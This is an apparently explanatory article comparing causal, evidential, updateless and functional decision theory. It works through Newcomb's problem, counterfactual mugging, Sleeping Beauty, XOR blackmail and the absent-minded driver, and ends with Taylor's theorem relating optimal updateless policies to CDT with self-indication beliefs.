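# Updateless decision theory compared with causal and evidential decision theory

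## What do causal, evidential and updateless decision theory each tell an agent to do?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. The two standard accounts in philosophy are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). CDT tells an agent to pick the act whose effects it expects to be best. EDT tells it to pick the act it would be gladdest to learn it was about to perform. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a newer proposal that grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. UDT tells an agent to find the general rule of conduct that seemed best before it had observed anything, and then do what that rule prescribes for its current situation.

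The three theories agree on most everyday choices. They differ in unusual cases, such as when a good predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, or when the agent faces the same choice several times and cannot tell the occasions apart.

### Acts, policies and expected utility

An *act* is one thing an agent does at one point of choice, such as taking a box or handing over a banknote. A *policy* is a rule that gives an act, or a probability distribution over acts, for every observation the agent might make. "Take an umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise toss a coin to decide" is a policy. To compare options, decision theorists give each possible outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the agent wants it. They multiply each utility by the outcome's probability and add the results to get the option's *expected utility*. If utility is measured in dollars, a coin flip for $20 or nothing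 has an expected utility of 10.

CDT, EDT and UDT all work with sums of this kind, but CDT and EDT disagree about which probabilities go into them. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she shouldn't study because, whether she passes her exam or fails it, she will have had more fun if she didn't. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. If she instead uses a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, studying comes out as the better choice. The probabilities therefore have to reflect the connection between the act and the outcome, and CDT and EDT differ on what sort of connection counts.

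In EDT any correlation counts. The agent asks how probable each outcome O is on the supposition that it performs act A:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O)

In CDT only causal influence counts. The agent considers the different ways in which the things it cares about might depend on what it does (philosophers call these "dependency hypotheses"), and Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the sum over those hypotheses K:

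U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

The weight on K stays the same whichever act the agent is considering. In the evidential formula the weights shift with the act.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for telling the theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

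A CDT agent takes both boxes. The million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing the agent does can change that. Let p be the agent's credence (degree of belief) that the million is there. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

An EDT agent takes only one box. In Schwarz's calculation, if the agent trusts the predictor to be right 95% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. By the same method, one-boxing is worth more whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

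Philosophers have argued over the case for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who took two left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but flying business class doesn't make them rich. They add that the successful one-boxers already had a million in front of them and passed up an extra $1,000. Schwarz also describes a friend who can see into the opaque box, wishes the agent well, and will signal "take both" whatever she sees. An agent who already knows what a better-informed adviser would recommend can follow that advice without waiting for the signal.

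EDT, too, gives counterintuitive advice when an act is a symptom of something bad but doesn't cause it. Suppose an agent is sure that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both the wish to smoke and cancer. In Schwarz's toy version, smoking adds 1 to utility and cancer subtracts 10, and the agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it abstains. Smoking then has an evidential expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so EDT tells the agent to give up a pleasure it believes is harmless.

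A case that Schwarz sets as an exercise bears more directly on UDT. The predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless it pays $100,000. An EDT agent pays. It knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes, because its choice will no longer be evidence about contents it can already see. Taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent expects $51,000 if it looks. If it pays not to look, it expects $950,000 minus the fee, or $850,000. This agent takes one box in the ordinary problem, but it can foresee that true information would lead it to make a choice it now wants to avoid.

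### Counterfactual mugging and the updateless answer

An agent updates on an observation by discarding every possibility that the observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. CDT and EDT, as philosophers usually apply them, both have the agent update before it evaluates its acts. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) devised a problem in which updating first costs the agent money under either theory.

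Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money. The agent will never meet Omega again.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
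|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is therefore a much better policy than refusing. Once the coin lands tails, the agent can no longer win the $10,000. A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying would only cause it to lose $100. An EDT agent also refuses. Paying would have been strong evidence about how Omega behaves on heads, but the agent has updated on tails and now gives heads a probability of zero. Both agents would have agreed to the deal if someone had described it to them the day before, so LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* classes CDT and EDT as dynamically inconsistent on this problem, meaning that the agent's plan and its later choice conflict even though its goals have not changed.

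An agent that knew about the game in advance could commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to give Omega the $100. But in his problem the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so only its way of making decisions can lead it to pay.

Wei Dai's post appeared that August, five months after Nesov's. It does not yet use the name "updateless decision theory", as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* notes. Dai treats the agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. He models the possible worlds as programs, some of which call S. The agent has a utility function over how those programs unfold. When it receives X, it considers each candidate output Y, works out how all the programs would probably run if S returned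 Y on input X, and returns the Y with the highest expected utility. He leaves the task of predicting how the programs would run to a "mathematical intuition" module, a placeholder for an open problem about reasoning under logical uncertainty.

The agent never discards worlds that X has ruled out. For counterfactual mugging, Wei Dai writes a short program with two branches, each with weight one half. He swaps heads and tails, which doesn't affect the result. The agent begins with $100. If returning "give $100" in one branch makes the prediction "give $100" correspondingly likely in the other, then with a perfect predictor, paying yields an average balance of $5,050 and refusing yields $100. Paying is better by $4,950, the same figure Nesov gives, so the agent pays even though it knows how the coin fell.

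A UDT agent responds to evidence, because it chooses Y as its output for the particular input it receives, but it doesn't change the weights it gives to possible worlds. Wei Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent sees the balls drawn one at a time. Before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. To maximise its average score over all possible orders of drawing, it should state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. After one red ball that is 4/9, the same answer an ordinary updating agent gives. Worlds in which the agent never receives the present input, and in which nothing depends on what it would do with that input, add the same amount to the score of every option, so including them doesn't change which option is best. In counterfactual mugging,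 the heads branch does affect the choice, because what happens there depends on what the agent would do on tails.

In the version of that post, which people now call UDT1.0, the agent chooses an action for the observation it has received, while in UDT1.1, which followed in February 2010, it chooses the whole mapping from observations to actions at once (the difference matters when several instances of the agent have to coordinate). The later version is the simpler to state. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, has the agent compute, for every possible mapping f,

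EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E runs over possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E on the supposition that it implements f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest value, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). The calculation does not use X until the last step. A policy that has the highest expected utility, judged before any observation, is *ex ante optimal*, and an "optimal UDT policy" is the same thing.

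UDT's recommendation here depends on the prior, the probabilities the agent started with. In the comments under Nesov's post, a reader named Caspian imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. If an agent thinks in advance that it will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p. Paying is worth more only if p is below about 0.33. UDT therefore tells an agent to pay Omega only if, before meeting either, it thought Omegas were sufficiently more common than No-megas.

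### Sleeping Beauty and beliefs about where one is

Counterfactual mugging is the example usually used to argue for UDT, but anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact that one exists and finds oneself in a certain position) first led Wei Dai to think in an updateless direction. He confirmed this in a comment under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. His earlier *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) begins with Sleeping Beauty and "indexical uncertainty in general", and Newcomb's problem comes near the bottom.

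Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, and beliefs about these things are called *self-locating beliefs*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces them with a story from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He knew all along that someone was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with the sack only when he realised that he was that shopper. For decision problems, the self-locating beliefs that matter are those about which moment, place or copy in a possible history one occupies.

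Sleeping Beauty is the standard test case. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes a version in which researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her twice, on Monday and on Tuesday, and after each waking they give her a drug that erases her memory of it. She knows the arrangement. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

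"Halfers" answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake up, so she has learnt nothing. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because, over many runs of the experiment, only a third of the wakings follow heads. Elga argues for 1/3 without relying on long-run frequencies. Beauty is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learnt that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations must be equally likely. The researchers don't need the result until after the Monday waking, so they could toss the coin then. If Beauty learnt that it was Monday, her credence in heads would be her credence that a fair coin, still to be tossed, will land heads, which is 1/2. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday, so all three situations have a probability of 1/3.

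Both answers generalise to rules that cover other problems. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), an agent's credence in a situation is proportional to the expected number of times it occurs with the agent's observation. Each of Beauty's three situations has a probability of 1/2 of occurring once, so each has an expected number of 1/2 and gets a credence of 1/3. SIA is also called generalised thirding, and the economists Piccione and Rubinstein call it "consistency".

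*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) points out that halfers disagree about how to extend their position beyond the original case. The version that matters for EDT is the *self-sampling assumption with the minimal reference class* (minimal SSA). Under this rule, all histories containing the agent's present observation keep their relative probabilities, and each history's share is divided equally among the occurrences of that observation within it. "Minimal" means that the agent counts only the moments at which it has exactly its present observation. Beauty's waking experience occurs in both histories, so heads keeps 1/2 and the two tails predicaments get 1/4 each. If Beauty now learns that it is Monday, that observation also occurs once in each history, so her credence in heads is still 1/2, which is why the rule is also called generalised double halfing. A halfer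 who updated in the ordinary way, by ruling out Tuesday and rescaling, would move to 2/3.

SIA and minimal SSA can give very different credences. Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, discusses a case in which Omega makes a million copies of an agent and tosses a coin with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. On heads, all the copies wake in green rooms. On tails, one copy wakes in a green room and the rest in red ones. Omega asks everyone in a green room to name the result of the toss, and the outcome is good if they name it correctly and very bad otherwise. A copy that wakes in a green room and follows SIA compares an expected 1,000 green rooms under heads with roughly one under tails, and is about 99.9% sure of heads. If it follows minimal SSA, its credence in heads stays at 1 in 1,000, because at least one copy wakes in a green room either way. A UDT agent doesn't have to choose between these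 credences. It follows the policy "say tails in a green room" because that policy succeeds with probability 0.999. cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, says more generally that the agent can act as though there were no fact about which of its copies it is.

Unlike a UDT agent, a CDT or EDT agent needs probabilities for the situation it is in before it can evaluate an act. Suppose that at each waking someone offers Beauty a ticket that costs c dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The policy of always buying loses c on heads and gains 2 × (1 − c) on tails. Its expected value before the coin toss is 1 − 1.5c, so a UDT agent buys at any price below about 67 cents. A CDT agent evaluates only the ticket in front of it. With SIA beliefs it gives tails a credence of 2/3 and also buys below 67 cents. With minimal SSA beliefs it gives tails a credence of 1/2 and buys only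 below 50 cents, so it refuses tickets between 50 and 67 cents even though the policy of buying them has positive expected value. For an EDT agent, buying now is also strong evidence of buying at the other waking, if there is one, so it counts the tails gain twice. With minimal SSA beliefs, it therefore buys below 67 cents.

In this bet, an agent that updates and evaluates single acts can choose exactly as a UDT agent does, provided that its decision theory is paired with suitable self-locating beliefs. For CDT with SIA, a theorem supports this match. But a bet on a coin is an easy case. It is much less obvious how self-locating beliefs could help an agent in counterfactual mugging, who seems to know where it is. This leaves open whether CDT or EDT, given suitable self-locating beliefs, chooses as UDT does in general.

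## Which counterfactuals does UDT itself use?

An updateless agent keeps the weights it gave to possible worlds before it saw anything. It still has to work out what would happen if it followed one policy instead of another, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to do that. The name UDT does not separate the choice not to update from the choice of counterfactuals.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes *action counterfactuals*, which concern what would follow if the agent acted differently, from *observation counterfactuals*, which concern what the world would be like if the agent had seen something different. In a card game that illustrates the second kind, Alice holds a high or a low card, which she may show to Bob, and she wants to keep a high card secret. If she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, so even when her card is low, she has to think about what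 would have happened if it had been high. The game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and a UDT agent handles both because it considers observation counterfactuals. UDT still needs an account of action counterfactuals, where the "action" is now a whole policy.

### Conditioning on a policy and intervening on it

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) sort decision theories by both choices. They draw each problem as a graph whose arrows stand for causal influence, with separate nodes for the agent's policy and its act. Let D be the act, π the policy, O what the agent has observed and U its utility.

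An agent *conditions* on an act by supposing that it has learnt it will perform the act, and then revising every belief that correlates with it. It *intervenes* on the act, written do(D), by supposing that something outside the situation set the act. Under an intervention only the act's effects change, while its causes stay as they were. The ordinary, updating theories evaluate acts in light of the observation:

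EDT: E[U | D, O]

CDT: E[U | do(D), O]

The updateless versions put the policy in place of the act and drop the observation:

Updateless EDT: E[U | π]

Updateless CDT: E[U | do(π)]

A third, logical version also intervenes, but on a mathematical fact. The agent supposes that its decision algorithm outputs the policy everywhere the algorithm runs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed the best-known theory of this kind, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*.

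An agent becomes updateless only if it both chooses among policies and stops conditioning on what it has seen. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that made only the first change would rarely differ from an ordinary CDT or EDT agent.

The transparent Newcomb problem shows the effect of not conditioning on an observation. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. (The prediction is conditional because a predictor that had to forecast the act itself would always be wrong about an agent that one-boxed only on seeing an empty box.) When CDT and EDT agents see the million, they take both boxes, since they have conditioned on the second box being full and prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent with the policy of two-boxing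 can expect, before seeing the boxes, 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent with the policy of one-boxing if the second box is full and two-boxing if it is empty can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. All three updateless versions choose the second policy.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, UDT's recommendation depends on which counterfactuals it uses. An agent and its duplicate choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither agent observes anything relevant beforehand, so being updateless doesn't affect the choice. An updateless EDT agent cooperates because its policy is evidence of its twin's. An updateless CDT agent defects because, although their shared source code is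 a common cause of both policies, physically changing one agent's policy wouldn't change the other's. The logical version of UDT recommends cooperation because if the algorithm's output were different, it would be different for both agents.

### A predictor that reads genes

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor works from the agent's genes. Suppose an adult agent chooses its policy for this problem in advance. If it uses updateless CDT, it treats the prediction as settled because its policy cannot alter its genes, and it takes both boxes, as an ordinary CDT agent does. An updateless EDT agent takes one box, because it treats its policy as evidence about its genes and therefore about the prediction. Neither agent has updated on anything, so the disagreement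 must come from their counterfactuals.

MacDermott and colleagues nevertheless list updateless CDT as one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because they have a different predictor in mind. Their graph has an arrow from the policy to the prediction, which is right if the predictor inspects the policy itself. In the genetic version, arrows run from the genes to both the policy and the prediction. Intervening on the policy cuts the arrow from the genes to the policy and leaves the prediction unchanged. The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, with source code in place of genes.

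For a causal reasoner, the best policy in advance also depends on how far in advance it is evaluated. Cooper and colleagues note that from a time before the agent's birth, one could imagine intervening on the genes themselves, and the causal calculation then favours one-boxing too. The evidential calculation favours one-boxing from both this earlier time and the later one.

The same split appears in counterfactual mugging. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers an agent that rebuilds itself to be updateless and then meets Omega, who says it made its prediction before the rebuilding. If the agent used CDT before rebuilding itself, it does not pay, because the rebuilding cannot have caused the prediction. If it used EDT, it can still decide to pay, because the rebuilding is evidence about what Omega predicted.

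However, an updateless EDT agent that conditions on policies still abstains from smoking when a gene causes both smoking and cancer, because a policy of smoking is evidence of the gene just as an act of smoking is. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should smoke in this case and also one-box in Newcomb's problem. They support this by arguing that a CDT agent would bind itself to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, since that raises its chance of getting $1 million, but would turn down a commitment never to smoke, which does nothing for its health. They also think the smoking case is a poor test of EDT, because if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and smoking would not correlate with the gene.

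### XOR blackmail

They regard XOR blackmail as a better test, and credit it to Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and the agent would pay, or the house has termites and the agent would refuse. ("XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true, here that the house has termites and that the agent would pay.) The agent reads all this in the letter. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%, and that termites don't affect how inclined an agent is to pay.

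| Policy on receiving the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes; lose $1,000 | No letter; lose $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter; lose nothing | Letter comes; lose $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

An EDT agent that receives the letter pays because, given the letter, paying means the house is free of termites, for a loss of $1,000, and refusing means it is infested, for a loss of $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because, whatever credence q it gives to termites after reading the letter, it expects to lose q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if it pays and q × $1,000,000 if it doesn't.

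An updateless EDT agent also refuses. Before any letter arrives, the agent's policy is not evidence about termites, so the agent assigns them a 1% chance whether its policy is to pay or refuse. The policy only determines whether the letter comes when there are termites or when there are none. Paying costs $1,000 in the 99% of cases without termites and saves nothing in the other 1%, so the paying policy is $990 worse on average.

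Yudkowsky and Soares stress that self-knowledge does not help the EDT agent in XOR blackmail, because it pays even if it is already sure that it will pay. In the smoking gene case, by contrast, philosophers have defended EDT by arguing that an agent that knows its own inclinations learns nothing more from its act. Dropping the update helps in XOR blackmail but not in the smoking gene case, where the unwanted correlation existed before the agent observed anything.

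### Supposing that an algorithm outputs something else

FDT is meant to agree with evidential decision theory about predictors and twins, but not about smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither influences the other, but both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. When two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on that function. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is related to the agent in the same way as one calculator is to the other. An FDT agent therefore lets the prediction vary with its decision, but holds a cancer-causing gene fixed because the gene computes nothing about that decision. Levinstein and Soares later defended the theory using the same notion of dependence in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

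In simplified notation, an FDT agent that observes x picks the act a with the highest value of

E[U | do(FDT(x) = a)]

where FDT(x) stands for the output of its own algorithm on x. A different observation gives the agent a different variable to intervene on, but it doesn't change the probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that ranges over whole policies, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

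An algorithm's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so if FDT(x) is "one-box", supposing that it is "two-box" means supposing something mathematically impossible. Philosophers call such suppositions *counterpossible*. Wei Dai's formulation has the same difficulty. His agent compares the possible outputs of its own algorithm, but the algorithm has only one output on a given input. All the other suppositions are false, and the "mathematical intuition" module must still supply probabilities for them. LessWrong describes his formulation as closer to EDT than to CDT. MacDermott and colleagues group it with FDT because it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking gene problem, though they caution that neither UDT nor FDT is formally defined precisely enough for a good comparison.

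Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any logical sentence, true or false, and returns the probability of everything else on the supposition that it is true, but they say it is not clear how to define one. Their formula takes as given a complete graph of what depends on the algorithm's output, and they call working out such graphs from evidence "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory. As a way round the problem, they also consider having the agent imagine using a different decision function, instead of imagining a different output from its own. This doesn't work, because the predictor modelled the function that the agent really uses. The agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the substitute, which again means supposing that the agent's own function has a different output.

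Wolfgang Schwarz, whose textbook chapter supplied the smoking example, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He objects that without a method for counterpossible suppositions the theory lacks its central part, and he gives three reasons to doubt that a method will be easy to find:

- In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT agents reasoned that way, then on the supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also hold a million.
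- The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while it makes the supposition. But arithmetic entails that the supposition is false, so its revised beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an existing theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from constraints on preference and belief, covers FDT as well, and that theorem requires coherent probabilities.
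- The output of an algorithm is not an event at a particular place and time. If the agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer in one problem, it is unclear whether its answers in other problems stay fixed. If they don't, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of some other act in some other problem.

Schwarz also argues that the supposition changes too much. He imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children, knows that they would make his life miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Such agents could exist, so this supposition involves no mathematical falsehood.

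Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the general complaint, and they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs only a narrow class of counterpossibles, about how predictions of its choice would differ if the choice were different, and people seem to reason about these quite well.

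Mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, so they can give some probability to each side. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent is nearly certain that its algorithm outputs one-boxing and must still suppose otherwise, which weakens the comparison. The second point is better, but workable intuitions about predictors fall well short of a general rule. Readers who replied to Schwarz mostly defended FDT on other grounds. One, without supplying a general rule, argued that the situations in which FDT does worse than CDT are impossible if the predictor is perfect. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind.

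MacDermott and colleagues compared what an agent would need to learn to apply each theory. For EDT, it could observe what similar agents did and how they fared. For CDT, it could assign acts at random, and for updateless CDT, it could assign policies at random. FDT requires knowing what happens under a logical intervention, and they know of no experiment that would reveal this, even in principle. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on cases like the smoking gene, which philosophers already doubt are well defined.

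### Verdicts compared

The table assumes that the predictor works from the agent's policy, except in cases that mention genes. MacDermott and colleagues give the verdicts for ordinary Newcomb, transparent Newcomb and the twin prisoner's dilemma. The other verdicts follow from the same definitions.

| Problem | Updating CDT | Updating EDT | Updating, logical | Updateless CDT | Updateless EDT | Updateless, logical (FDT) |
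|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | two-box | one-box | one-box | one-box | one-box | one-box |
| Newcomb with genes, judged after birth | two-box | one-box | depends | two-box | one-box | depends |
| Transparent Newcomb, full box | two-box | two-box | two-box | one-box | one-box | one-box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking gene | smoke | abstain | smoke | smoke | abstain | smoke |
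| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay | pay | pay |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse, if it updates first | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Under logical counterfactuals, whether the agent one-boxes in gene-based Newcomb depends on how the predictor uses the genes. If the predictor uses them to infer which algorithm the agent will run, and then works out what that algorithm outputs, the prediction depends on the output and the agent one-boxes. If the predictor relies only on a statistical link between a gene and one-boxing, the gene is like the one for smoking and the agent two-boxes.

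In XOR blackmail, whether the updating logical agent pays depends on the order of its steps. If it first revises its credence in termites and then supposes a different output, that credence stays fixed and it refuses. If it first supposes that it would pay and then takes the letter into account, it concludes that there are no termites, so it pays, as the EDT agent does.

### The version in the formal results

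Theorems that compare UDT with CDT and EDT require a definition of the best policy, and Cooper and colleagues use an evidential one. They score a policy by the expected utility of an agent that follows it, and let everything that depends on the policy vary with it, whether or not the dependence is causal. An "optimal UDT policy" in their formal results is therefore one that maximises E[U | π], as updateless EDT recommends. Causal ex ante utility gives the same answer if it is evaluated from a point early enough that all the dependence is causal.

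This choice avoids Schwarz's objection, because the description of each problem already specifies how a predictor or twin behaves under every policy. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection, that an EDT agent certain of its choice cannot condition on any alternative, because the alternatives have probability zero. Schwarz replies that many writers reject the view that such conditional probabilities are undefined. This dispute doesn't affect the formal results, because they assign an expected utility to every policy directly, regardless of how likely the agent is to adopt it.

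The simplest setting for those results is a memoryless Cartesian environment, in which an agent acts one or more times and sees only its current observation. In this setting, a policy is connected to the world only through the actions it produces, so its causal and evidential scores are the same.

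## Why is every optimal UDT policy also open to CDT with SIA?

A CDT agent in the middle of a problem uses self-locating beliefs to choose a single act, not a whole policy. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016) proves that, in these environments, if a CDT agent expects to follow an ex ante optimal policy and uses SIA to judge where it might be, no act will look better to it than the acts the policy prescribes.

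The theorem concerns what CDT permits. It doesn't show that CDT would lead an agent to the optimal policy, and CDT with SIA also permits some worse policies.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (worth 1). The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

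He would like to continue at the first junction and exit at the second. No policy can tell him to do that, because a policy gives one instruction per observation and he makes the same observation at both junctions. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by tossing a coin at each junction, which gives him an expected 1.25. In general, if he continues with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his ex ante expected utility is

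U(p) = 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p. It is zero at p = 2/3, where the driver's expected payoff is 4/3, so continuing with probability 2/3 is the ex ante optimal policy.

The driver has to randomise afresh at each junction. If he tossed one coin in the bar to decide between "always exit" and "always continue", his expected payoff would be only 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising at the point of choice can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent may make the same observation twice in one run, which they call *absentmindedness*. They credit the result to a 1957 paper by Isbell.

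### The general setting

Taylor's theorem covers any problem with the following parts.

| Part | What it is | In the driver's problem |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations that can arise | The first junction X, the second junction Y and the three endings |
| Initial state, s₀ | Where the problem starts | X |
| Observation function, m | What the agent sees in each state | "A junction", at both X and Y |
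| Actions | What the agent can do | Exit or continue |
| Transition function, t | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action | Continuing at X leads to Y for certain |
| Terminal states | Where the problem ends | The disastrous area, home and the motel |
| Utility function, u | The value of each terminal state | 0, 4 and 1 |

At each step the agent makes an observation and acts, and the transition function, which includes coin tosses and other chance events, gives the probabilities for the next state. A policy π gives the probability π(a | o) of taking action a after observation o. The environment is "memoryless" because these probabilities can depend only on the current observation. An agent with memory can still fit this description if what it remembers counts as part of its current observation. The environment is "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of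 mind and matter, because the agent is separate from the world and affects it only by acting.

Demski (2019) notes in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that computer scientists would call such an environment a memoryless partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Taylor also assumes that the expected number of steps before the end is finite from any state and under any policy, which keeps the visit frequencies in the proof finite.

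Sleeping Beauty's bets fit this description directly. Taylor says that Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging also fit if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. The copy's choice is then another act by the same agent elsewhere in the environment.

### What a CDT agent calculates

Suppose the agent expects to follow a policy π. Let V(s) be its expected utility from state s onwards under that policy. At a terminal state, V(s) is simply u(s). Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in state s now and following π at every later step:

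Q(s, a) = Σ t(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′. In a state that isn't terminal, V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions π might take there, and the policy's ex ante utility U(π) is V(s₀).

The agent also needs the *visit frequency* F(s) of each state s, which is the expected number of times it is in s during one run under π. SIA makes the agent's credence in a state proportional to this number, so an agent that observes o gives weight F(s) to each state s that shows o, and zero to the others. Taylor doesn't rescale these weights to sum to 1. Rescaling wouldn't change which action is best, and it would mean dividing by zero for an observation that never occurs under π.

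The driver reaches X once and Y with probability p, so F(X) = 1 and F(Y) = p. His credence in X is 1/(1 + p) and his credence in Y is p/(1 + p). The values of his acts are:

- Q(X, exit) = 0 and Q(X, continue) = 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p
- Q(Y, exit) = 4 and Q(Y, continue) = 1

Taylor's condition on a policy is that whenever π(a | o) > 0, the action a must maximise

Σ F(s) · Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over the states that show o. In words, every action the policy sometimes takes on an observation must have the highest expected utility by the lights of an agent with SIA beliefs.

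This expected utility is causal. Q(s, a) varies the agent's present action and holds everything else fixed, including what the agent did earlier and what it will do if it makes the same observation again. The weights F(s) also don't depend on which action the agent is considering. Joyce's formula for CDT has the same structure. Each hypothesis "I am in s, and I follow π at all other times" specifies how the outcome depends on the present act, so it serves as a dependency hypothesis K.

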